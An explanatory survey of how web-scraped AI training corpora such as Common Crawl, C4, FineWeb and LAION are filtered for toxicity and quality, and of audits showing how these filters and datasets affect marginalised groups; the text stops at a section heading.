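# Marginalised groups in web-scraped AI training data, and what toxicity and quality filters remove

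## How web pages become training data, and what each filter does

A large AI model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text or captioned images that can contain billions of documents. Most of it comes from the open web. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so it picks up the patterns in the corpus, including which people appear, how often and in what contexts. Some groups rarely appear, and some of the web pages about them are hateful, sexual or stereotyped.

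Developers therefore filter the web before they train on it. They want to remove spam and broken pages, which make models worse, and abuse and pornography, which models may later imitate. But with billions of pages to judge, a filter has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as one word or a resemblance to Wikipedia. A harmless page by or about a marginalised group can look the same on those signals as a page developers want to remove. Whether such a page ends up in the training data depends on the details of each step, beginning with the choice of pages to collect.

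### The crawl

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small California nonprofit has given away since 2008. Baack (2024) studied the organisation for Mozilla in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, interviewing its director and main crawl engineer, who were then two of its three employees. At least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the training data of GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

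The archive is not a copy of the web, nor a random sample of it. In August 2023 Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion page addresses, and each monthly crawl fetches only three to five billion. What gets in depends mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality, which the crawler computes for every web domain x:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over all other domains y

Here d(y, x) is the number of links a reader must follow to get from y to x. A domain that links straight to x adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing. The score determines whether the crawler visits a domain and how many of its pages it takes, with some extra points for pages it has not fetched lately. Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites, but Common Crawl's staff preferred harmonic centrality because they thought it resisted spam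 better. The measure is still in use, and the April newsletter of Common Crawl (2026) announced a tool for following a domain's score over time.

A forum that few outside sites link to scores low, no matter how much its members write. Baack concludes that domains of digitally marginalised communities are less likely to enter the archive. A page whose address circulates only on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, will never enter it. Sites with very high scores, such as Wikipedia, are in every crawl. About half of each crawl consists of addresses that earlier crawls had fetched.

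English dominates for two reasons. First, it is the most common language on the web, used by 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Second, the crawler's machines are in the United States, so a site with several language versions may serve them the English one. The crawl engineer told Baack that language and regional coverage would be the first thing to fix, given time and resources. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) says that Common Crawl's work increasingly focuses on languages overlooked in large web datasets.

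Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in a country would "want that material in there", and that users of the data are responsible for sorting it. Spam is the only content that staff watch for and block by hand. Developers who start from Common Crawl therefore have to decide for themselves what is harmful.

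### From page to clean text

The first step is to separate a page's text from its menus, cookie notices and code. Common Crawl offers its own plain-text version of every page, but many developers extract the text from the raw pages themselves. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is worth the extra work. They were building FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. At each stage, they trained small models that differed only in their data and compared their scores on standard tests. Models trained on the freshly extracted text did clearly better than those trained on Common Crawl's version.

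The next step is language identification. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, and the developer sets a minimum. For C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus that Google made from the April 2019 snapshot, a page needed a probability of at least 0.99 of being in English, while FineWeb required only 0.65. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used a minimum of 0.69 for its Hindi corpus. A higher minimum is more likely to exclude pages in varieties of English that were rare in the classifier's training data, because their unfamiliar spelling and grammar lower the estimated probability.

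The next step is rule-based cleaning. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the C4 corpus, lists its rules in full. Google's engineers kept only lines that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped lines of fewer than three words, pages of fewer than five sentences, and any page with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. These rules don't depend on a page's topic, but they favour conventionally punctuated writing, because chat, verse and casual forum posts often lack a closing full stop.

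Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removes about 30% of tokens, which they thought was too much. They replaced it with a milder rule that drops pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens. To find candidate rules, they took two versions of an old snapshot, one that had produced better models and one that had produced worse, compared them on more than 50 statistics, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave 16 candidates, and they kept three after further training runs. They judged every rule by models' average score on general benchmarks, so "quality" at this stage means whatever improves that score. A rule could pass this test while removing most of some small community's writing.

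### Filters for offensive content

The crudest tool is the blocklist, a list of words any one of which is enough to get a page removed. C4's engineers used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which has over 400 entries. Engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock had written it to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search box, where a false match does almost no harm because the user simply sees a different suggestion. In C4, a false match removed the whole page, regardless of how the word was used.

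In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr asked one of C4's creators why the team had used a public word list. Nobody on the team of nine was responsible for the dataset as such, and they did not want to write their own definition of acceptable web content, which Google would not have let them publish anyway. A ready-made list left that judgement to somebody else, and the creator called it "the best bad option". The list removed content by and about marginalised people, an effect Orr reports as "somewhat expected but not intended". *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-language model for phones, still uses word lists to remove profane text.

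With a web-address blocklist, the developer discards every page from a listed domain, or with certain words in its address, before reading any text. For RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus from the Technology Innovation Institute, the developers combined a list of 4.6 million addresses with a score for suspicious words in the address. The University of Toulouse had collected the list, mainly to control internet use in schools. The developers argued that this method harms minorities less than word lists or classifiers do. That is plausible, because a health page can use the word "sex" in its text without being removed. But Baack points out that nobody had independently checked the claim, and that the filter targeted only adult content. It keeps racist text on unlisted sites, and it removes every page of any harmless site that the list's compilers classed as adult material.

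A toxicity classifier scores the text itself, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Toxicity is usually defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion, a definition that the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats. This definition comes from online comment moderation, and developers have to make several further decisions to turn it into a filter for the web.

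Apertus, an open Swiss model whose training data covers 1,811 languages, is a well-documented example. Its developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages (*Apertus*, 2025). Most of their examples came from a collection rated on five scales: bias by race or origin, bias by gender or sexuality, bias by religion, bias by ability, and violence and abuse. Toxic examples were scarce, so the team counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any scale, and trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. One model converts each document into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses those numbers to calculate a score. Because four of the five scales concern hostility to a group, the toxic examples are likely to contain many group names. This is one reason such classifiers can wrongly flag harmless text that uses the same names.

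The threshold is also a choice. The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language it filtered. This rule removes 5% whether one document in ten is abusive or one in a thousand. If few are abusive, the rest of the 5% must be documents that only resemble abuse. The team applied no toxicity or quality filter outside the 20 languages with the most data, because it had too little text in the other languages to discard any. Abusive documents in those languages therefore stayed in the training data.

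### Filters for quality

Quality filters usually remove far more than toxicity filters. One widespread kind starts from a reference set, a collection that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. A classifier learns to tell documents in the reference set from ordinary web pages, scores the whole crawl, and the developer keeps the top fraction. According to Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, GPT-3, Meta's first LLaMA, Google's PaLM and the open corpus DCLM all relied on some version of this. They also worked out what the score measures. A perfect classifier would give document x the score

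q(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of meeting x in the reference set and p_web(x) the probability of meeting it on the ordinary web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. A page can therefore do well in either of two ways, by resembling the reference set or by being unlike the rest of the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on web pages selected with increasingly strict filters, each based on a reference set. Scores on a school-science test generally rose as the filters tightened. However, for all but one of the reference sets, the models became worse at predicting the reference set beyond a certain point. The filters had kept pages that were far from the ordinary web but did not closely resemble the reference set. This is bad for a group whose members write mostly on social media and forums, and seldom for encyclopedias, because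 their writing is unlike the reference set and close to the ordinary web.

Which pages the filter keeps then depends on the choice of reference. The nonprofit EleutherAI built Pile-CC, a much-used filtered version of Common Crawl, by comparing pages with those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Baack notes that Reddit's users are mostly white and male. EleutherAI also set the threshold to produce a corpus of the size it needed, rather than to separate good writing from bad.

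Perplexity filters need no examples of bad text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model is surprised by a passage of n words:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(word i | the words before it) )

A low perplexity means that the model could easily predict the words on a page. The CCNet pipeline scores pages with small models trained on each language's Wikipedia and removes those above a set perplexity. These models use only five words at a time, so their scores depend on phrasing and hardly at all on argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the English text that passes a Wikipedia standard as mainly Standard American English, written in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal register. A memoir does not fit that description, whoever wrote it, because memoirs are usually in the first person.

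More recently, developers have used language models to grade pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They based the scale on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour only technical papers. Grading every page with Llama 3 would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to imitate its grades and ran that model on all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed about 91% of the tokens, leaving 1.3 trillion out of 15 trillion.

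Filtering FineWeb for educational value raised accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on the filtered and unfiltered text predicted writing from particular sources. The model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting text from the far-right site Gab and the message board 4chan, as one would hope, but it was also better at predicting a collection of tweets in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. A filter for educational value does not distinguish between abuse and everyday talk in a dialect, because neither is educational.

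The standard tool for filtering images with captions is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image and its caption each into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and was trained on many image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and keeps the pair if the cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.3. Because this measures how well the caption matches the image, a pornographic image with an accurate pornographic caption passes. The filter may also remove a wedding photograph from a culture that was rare in CLIP's training data, if the model doesn't associate the clothes with the word "wedding".

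### Duplicates and the final mix

Much of the text on the web is duplicated. Developers remove the duplicates because models learn more from new text and are less likely to memorise text that isn't repeated. C4's engineers kept only the first copy of any three-sentence passage. Most later pipelines use MinHash, which finds near-copies without comparing every pair of pages. FineWeb's software split each document into runs of five words and computed 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 buckets of eight. It counted two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints matched in at least one bucket. If two documents share a proportion J of their five-word runs, the probability that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − J^8)^14, or about 77% when J is 0.75.

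Deduplication is mostly neutral. But when Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots at once, they found that the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that survived was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertising and more lists of keywords. Pages that nobody copies and that don't last from one crawl to the next are often junk, but such a page may also be someone's only post.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports document counts for the whole pipeline behind the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name. The pipeline began with 252.6 billion web documents. Blocklists, rules and language identification left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then scored each remaining document for quality, using mainly answers from a Reddit forum and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and another sorted the documents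 into 24 topics. Training used 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number.

The final stage removed some documents and repeated others. In one example Ettinger and colleagues give, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times, so a document that passes every filter can still count for a seventh as much as another. They also set the weight of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixtures and seeing which did best on benchmarks. This greatly raised the share of science and software.

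### Which corpora use which filters

Wang and colleagues describe the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering, but practice varies, and not every corpus has all three. The table draws on the developers' accounts and on Penedo and colleagues' comparison of earlier corpora. "None named" means that these sources mention no filter of that type.

| Corpus | Filter for offensive content | Filter for quality |
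|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | Word blocklist | Rules |
| CC-100 (2019) | None named | Perplexity against Wikipedia |
| Pile-CC (2020) | None named | Classifier with pages upvoted on Reddit as reference |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Web-address blocklist and address keywords | Rules |
| Dolma, web part (2024) | Rules and toxicity classifier | Rules |
| FineWeb (2024) | Web-address blocklist | Rules |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | As FineWeb | Rules, then model-graded educational value |
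| Apertus (2025) | Toxicity classifiers in nine languages | Classifiers, including educational value, in larger languages |
| Dolma 3, web part (2025) | Web-address blocklist | Rules, then reference-set classifier and topic weights |

Recent corpora use word blocklists less often than earlier ones did. Penedo and colleagues list the C4 rules they adopted for FineWeb, and C4's word blocklist is not among them. The main account of Dolma 3's web text mentions no toxicity classifier, though the original Dolma had one. Quality filters, meanwhile, have become stricter. If harmless text by or about a marginalised group is disappearing from recent corpora, a quality filter is at least as likely to be the cause as a toxicity filter.

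All of this concerns open corpora. OpenAI said nothing about GPT-4's pretraining data and Meta said nothing about Llama 2's, and Baack could not tell whether either model used Common Crawl. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the topics companies disclose least about. Outsiders can measure how C4's blocklist affected particular groups because they can rerun it, but they cannot do this for most of the models people use.

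### Two kinds of harm, and how to measure a loss

Filtering can reduce one kind of harm and increase another. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, as when a model demeans its members, repeats stereotypes about them, or leaves them out. Allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of something, such as jobs, credit or medical care. Ziems and colleagues use a separate category, quality-of-service harm, for models that work worse for some users, but allocative harm in its broad sense includes this, because worse service is also less of a benefit. Deleting pages full of slurs may make a model less insulting, but if the same filter deletes pages in which people use those words among themselves, the model may also understand those people less well.

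It also matters whether a filter removes text about a group or text by its members. A newspaper article on a court case over transgender athletes is about transgender people, whoever wrote it, while a transgender woman's post on how to prune roses is by a member of the group but doesn't mention it. Word blocklists mostly risk removing text about groups, because they react to vocabulary. Language identification and perplexity filters mostly risk removing text by group members, because they react to how people write. A corpus can therefore keep plenty of text about a group and lose most of the text by its members, and Ziems and colleagues warn that quality filters favour outsiders' accounts in this way. Researchers can find text about a group by searching for words, but text by its members is harder to find because the writers have to reveal who they are or use a recognisable dialect. Most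 studies measure only one of the two.

For either kind, the basic quantity is the removal rate, the share of a group's documents that a filter deletes. If a group makes up a share s of the documents before filtering, the filter removes a fraction r_g of the group's documents, and it removes a fraction r of all documents, then the group's share afterwards is

s′ = s(1 − r_g) / (1 − r)

In an invented corpus of one million documents, 10,000, or 1%, are about some group. A filter removes 40% of these and 6% of the rest, which leaves 6,000 documents about the group and 930,600 others. The overall removal rate is 6.34%, and the group's share falls to 0.01 × 0.60 / 0.9366, or about 0.64%. This further loss is called exclusion amplification, and it occurs whenever a filter removes documents about an already scarce group at a higher rate than documents in general.

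In the formula, the change in a group's share depends on the ratio of the two pass rates (the shares of documents that survive), not on the gap between the removal rates. A strict filter can therefore cut a group's share sharply even when the gap is small. If a quality filter removes 91% of all documents and 95% of the group's, the gap is only four percentage points, against almost 34 in the example above. Yet the group's share falls by 44%, because 5% of its documents survive against 9% overall. Small differences also add up across filters. If three successive filters each pass 90% of documents in general but 80% of a small group's, the group loses about 30% of its share, although no single filter looks very unfair. The same formula works for a pipeline like Olmo 3's, which repeats some documents, with the average number of copies in place of the pass rate.

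The formula starts from the documents the crawler collected, so it doesn't account for people the crawler missed. It also treats all documents alike. If a group loses 40% of its documents, the loss may be mainly pornography and abuse or mainly writing by the group's own members. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the raw crawl contained.

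## Counts of hateful, sexual and stereotyped content in scraped data

Researchers usually study the contents of scraped data by running a detector over a sample and reporting the percentage of items it flags. Writers on AI often cite these percentages as proof that marginalised groups are "over-represented" in hateful or sexual material. "Over-represented" can mean that the data contains many harmful items, that harmful items make up a large share of all the data, or that they make up a larger share of the text and images about one group than of those about other groups.

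Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains one million hateful ones, and 200,000 documents mention some small group, of which 40,000 are hateful. A million is a large number, but it is only 0.1% of the corpus. Yet a fifth of what a model reads about the group is hateful, which is 200 times the average. If h stands for "is hateful" and g for "mentions the group", the degree of over-representation is

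R = P(h | g) / P(h) = P(g | h) / P(g)

Showing that a group is over-represented in hateful content requires either one of two ratios or a direct comparison between groups. The first ratio divides the hateful share of the group's documents by the hateful share of all documents. The second divides the group's share of hateful documents by its share of all documents. By Bayes' rule the two are always equal, so a researcher can measure whichever is easier. Most audits, however, report only the number of harmful items and their share of the whole.

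### Hate speech and pornography in web text

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) made one of the first such counts. They took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's snapshot from late 2020, which gave 5.8 million pages after language filtering, and tried three ways of finding hate speech. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of pages. HateSonar, a simpler classifier trained on forum and Twitter posts, flagged 4.02%. The third method, which flagged pages with at least three matches to a list of hateful terms, flagged 6.38%.

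The three figures are close, but the methods picked out different pages. The word list found racial slurs, HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's results also depend heavily on how many matches it requires. It flags 17.78% of pages for hateful content if one match is enough and 1.16% if it takes ten. For sexual content, the same thresholds give 2.36% and 0.73%. Luccioni and Viviano looked at samples of the flagged pages but did not estimate how many were actually hateful. A history of segregation can easily contain three slurs, and longer pages have more chances to reach any threshold.

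They also sorted the pages into three equal groups by perplexity, the measure that some quality filters use. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best-scoring third and 1.98% of the worst. DELIMIT detected hate speech at about the same rate in both, 5.77% and 5.66%. A perplexity filter removes much of the pornography but leaves most of the hate speech, which is often written in ordinary sentences.

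*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), reports a much lower figure for hate. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Their instructions separated "toxic" pages, which promote a harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it neutrally or critically, as a news report on a racist attack does. The table gives the results for two of their five categories, with the total for all five in the last column.

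| Corpus | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence | Harmful sexual content | Discusses sexual topics | Toxic in any category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.9% |

Luccioni and Viviano's rates for hate in Common Crawl are at least 20 times as high as Mendu and colleagues' 0.2%. The samples come from different crawls, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined hate. Luccioni and Viviano used detectors trained on short posts, which flag hostile words wherever they occur on a page, whereas Mendu and colleagues classified pages by their purpose. In their Common Crawl sample, pages discussing hate or violence outnumbered pages promoting it by six to one, and in FineWeb by about twelve to one, so a detector that cannot distinguish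 the two will mostly flag discussion.

The share of pages promoting hate is slightly higher in the filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, than in raw Common Crawl. Filtering can raise this share without adding hateful pages, because removing shopping pages increases the share of everything else. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to remove, and fewer pages of news, health and law. They attribute the lower toxicity of C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters, although FineWeb's developers did not use C4's word list.

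GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Two experts labelled 491 pages, and on these the model found 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence. Of the pages it flagged for this, 73% were correct. Many of its errors were on pages that reported someone else's hateful statement. These figures do not carry over directly to the web, because the team had chosen the test pages to include many harmful ones. About one in eleven promoted hate or violence, against perhaps two or three in a thousand in the corpora. For a rare kind of page, even a very low rate of false alarms matters. If a detector finds a fraction r of the hateful pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, and the true share of hateful pages is π, then the share it flags is

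a = rπ + f(1 − π)

The detector flags 0.2% of pages and catches 61% of the harmful ones, so the true share of harmful pages is 0.33% if there are no false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand, the true share is 0.16%, and half the flagged pages are harmless. The test set is far too small to distinguish between these cases, so the 0.2% figure is good evidence that harmful pages are rare, but it doesn't establish their exact share.

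Settling this requires people to read what the detector flags. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) did so on a small scale for Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus of about three trillion tokens. They drew 200,000 documents at random and asked four language models which ones met any of three published definitions of extremism. The models flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents each. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked the flagged documents and confirmed between 217 and 280 for each model, so the four models' counts differed much less after the check.

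Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed texts closely. She judged ten to be extremist, nine of them right-wing, and six more to be hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news articles, and another four were heated political discussions from outside Europe and North America, which she could not classify without knowing the context. From this the two researchers estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. The estimate is rough because, with only 30 texts read, the share of confirmed texts that are extremist or hateful could plausibly be anywhere from just over a third to 70%. It is also a lower bound, because nobody checked the documents that the models had not flagged.

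Dolma has about five billion documents apart from computer code, so one in 2,000 would be 2.5 million such documents. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be hundreds of thousands. They remained after Dolma's developers ran a toxicity classifier over its web pages. Lists of blocked web addresses would not have caught many of them either. The 16 texts that Mattheis confirmed came from 16 different sites, and many were comments on message boards and general information sites.

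*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish a "data safety report card" for every corpus, with the spread of safety scores in a sample and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. Long pages don't inflate a rate per token, but counting phrases doesn't account for how a writer uses them, and it gives no rate for any particular group.

The text audits so far show that harmful documents are numerous and that hateful ones make up a small share of the total, between 0.05% and 6% depending on the definition and the detector. None reports what share of the text about Muslims, Black people or gay people is hateful.

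### Labels and captions in image collections

Some of the worst content in older image collections was in the labels. In *Large datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined 80 Million Tiny Images, whose categories came from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories included racial slurs, each with images filed under it. The curators withdrew the whole dataset after the press reported the findings.

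Prabhu and Birhane also studied ImageNet, the collection that did most to start the current wave of image recognition. They searched its most popular subset, of about 1.2 million images, using models that estimated age, gender and sexual content, and then picked out by hand the pornographic images and those taken up women's skirts or secretly on beaches. They could identify some of the people shown with a face-search engine. Most were women, and they included teachers and doctors. Prabhu and Birhane did not publish the number or location of these images, to avoid leading others to them, so their work shows that harmful images exist but not what share of the collection they make up. The share matters less for this kind of harm, because a woman whose photograph was taken and distributed without her consent is harmed however many other images the collection holds.

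Later collections dropped hand-made categories and took captions from the web. LAION-400M, which the nonprofit LAION released in 2021, contains 414 million images from pages in Common Crawl. Each caption is the image's alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. LAION kept an image and its caption only if their CLIP similarity, a model's score for how well the two match, was at least 0.3. It then built a larger set the same way, and the English part of that set, LAION-2B-en, has over two billion pairs.

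In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the share of hateful captions in LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B-en, sampling 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. They scored each caption with pysentimiento, an open-source tool trained to detect racism and misogyny, which gives separate probabilities that a text is hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. The share of captions with at least one probability above 0.5 was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The increase was still 12% when they compared the top of the first figure's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. LAION-2B-en also had the higher rate at every other threshold they tried.

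With samples this large, the rise is not due to chance, but the two sets differ in more than size. LAION's makers lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger set, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the rise. They also suggest that the makers drew on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to find enough pairs. A larger set built with the same threshold from the same kinds of pages might therefore show no rise. The number of flagged captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, nearly all of it because the second set is more than five times as big. These counts don't show whether models trained on the larger set behave worse.

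A caption can also be hateful when its image is not. LAION scores each image for how likely it is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with pysentimiento's hate scores for the captions. Among images above LAION's suggested safety threshold, 6.25% had a caption with a hate score over 0.5, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the rest make up the great majority of the collection, and they included harmless pictures with captions describing sexual violence against women. An audit of images alone would miss these captions, while pornography with a bland description would get past an audit of captions alone.

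### What the data shows about particular groups

The best-known evidence about particular groups comes from *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), which audited LAION-400M in the month it came out. The researchers typed ordinary words into LAION's online search page. "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "black woman" all returned images from pornographic sites, as did "aunty" and "abuela", the Spanish word for grandmother. Some of the images showed rape.

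These results prove that the images are in the collection, but not that they are typical of it. The search page used CLIP to rank hundreds of millions of images by similarity to the query and displayed the closest ones. A few dozen pornographic images could therefore top the results for "Latina" even if most of the collection's images of Latinas are not pornographic, especially if CLIP itself associates the word with pornography.

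Birhane and colleagues took every pair with a given word in its caption and checked the caption and web address for any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". At least one of these terms appeared in 34.1% of the 34,516 pairs for "desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 28.2% of the 37,769 pairs for "Latina", and 16.4% of the 16,766 pairs for "nun".

This is the right kind of figure because it gives a share within a group, but the method is crude. "Hot" can describe the weather or a meal, and if the program matched strings of letters rather than whole words, it also counted every address containing "photo" or "hotel". LAION's own image-based tag marked 79% of the flagged "desi" pairs as unlikely to be unsafe. The auditors took this as a sign that the tag was unreliable, but their word list could equally have been at fault.

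There was also no comparison word, such as "European" or "woman", so the figures alone cannot show that these groups fare worse than others. The tag allows a rough check, because LAION had said that under 1% of the whole collection was unsafe. The tag marked at least 2.4% of the "Latina" pairs as unsafe. The tagged share may be higher, because the audit reports the tag only for pairs that the word list had already caught. For "desi" the minimum is 0.5%. If LAION's estimate came from the same tag, there is some support for over-representation of unsafe content among the "Latina" pairs, but the question remains open for "desi".

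The audit also illustrates how the CLIP filter could have made the dataset worse. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, the caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, too low to enter LAION-400M. A caption calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. The auditors wrote both captions themselves, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. Because CLIP selected what entered LAION, counts of the dataset's contents may not match the web as a whole.

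Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, produced much stronger evidence by labelling the people in the 91% of the collection that was still online when they downloaded it in 2022. Software found 200 million people who appeared large enough in the image to judge, across 108 million images. Classifiers then labelled their apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity, but could not tell the ethnicity of more than half of them. About 28% were labelled White, roughly four times as many as were labelled Black, the next largest group.

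The team then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the collection. This comparison gives R, calculated from the right-hand side of the formula above.

| Apparent group | Share of crime-word images relative to share of collection |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 3.06 |
| Black | 1.51 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.20 |
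| Latino | 1.19 |
| South Asian | 1.13 |
| East Asian | 0.78 |
| White | 0.78 |

An image of someone who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as likely as the average image to have a crime word in its caption, and about four times as likely as an image of someone who looked White. People who look Middle Eastern are also under-represented in the collection as a whole, where they are among the scarcest groups.

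The tone of the captions showed a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 40% of captions for people who appeared Middle Eastern were negative, the highest figure for any group. Men appeared with crime words 57% more often than expected from their share of the collection, and 33% of their captions were negative, against 21% for women. Sentiment-scoring tools count a caption that sexualises a woman in admiring words as positive, so the lower figure for women doesn't mean the collection treats them well.

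The first of two main reasons for caution concerns the labels. Two people checked 648 images, and the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier is therefore about as good as a person, but apparent ethnicity is partly a matter of opinion. The team also noticed that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was hardly visible. If the ethnicity classifier similarly relied on deserts or military uniforms to label people Middle Eastern, it would place too many people from war photographs in that group and inflate the 3.06 figure.

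The second reason is that the person in a picture whose caption contains a crime word may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than a criminal. Some of the association probably reflects what news agencies photograph in the Middle East. Each caption may be accurate, but a model trained on them can still learn to link the group with crime.

Girrbach and colleagues found evidence that models pick up such patterns, at least for gender. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", they calculated how often the matching images showed women and how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women. The share of images showing women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the models' associations, depending on which photographs they used to test the models. The test was inconclusive for ethnicity because too few of the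 words occurred with non-White people.

For text, the closest equivalent is *BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024), which compares C4 with a corpus Wang and Levy built from companies' filings with the US financial regulator. They argue that random samples are a poor way to look for hostility to a group, because toxic text is rare and a sample can easily miss the worst of it. Instead, they selected sentences containing a word for a group and scored them with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Sentences with "Asian" scored 72.4% lower on average in the filings than in C4, and sentences with "LGBTQ" scored 88.8% lower.

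Both sets of sentences contain the same word, so the difference in scores must come from the rest of the sentence rather than from how the classifier scores the word itself. This makes the comparison more robust than most. But company lawyers write politely about every subject, so sentences containing "table" might also score far lower in filings than in C4. The result shows that text can mention these groups often without being hostile, but not that C4 is more hostile to them than to other groups. Testing that requires comparing groups within C4, as researchers have done with sentiment towards Arab and Jewish people. A toxicity score would also miss some demeaning text, such as stereotyped imitations of African American Language.

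Some skewed depictions are not hostile. *SoUnD Framework* (2023), which presents a method for checking how datasets represent people, found about 110,000 uses of terms for old age in C4. The words most associated with these terms included "dementia" and "degeneration", and the typical topics were medical conditions, assisted living and skin care. Filters for hate or pornography would not remove such pages, and deleting them would make older people, who are already scarce in the data, even scarcer.

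The same authors looked at words for sexual identities in LAION-400M captions and found that sexual topics were prominent for many of them. This was also true of "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was gay and lesbian pornography. The pattern therefore arises partly because web pages tend to use any explicit word for a sexual orientation in a sexual context. This does little harm to straight people, because most captions on pictures of them don't mention their orientation. Captions on pictures of gay people's ordinary lives may not mention it either, but then a model can't connect those pictures with the word "gay".

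By one estimate, filtering out sexual content may remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms. Even a filter that made no mistakes could cause such a loss, because the share of a group's items it removed would equal the share that was harmful. If 45% of the captions with some identity term were pornographic, compared with 3% of all captions, a perfect filter would leave the term with 0.55/0.97, or about 57%, of its former share of the data. The remaining captions would be better but fewer, and any harmless captions that a real filter removed by mistake would add to the loss.

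## Before-and-after comparisons of filtered web text

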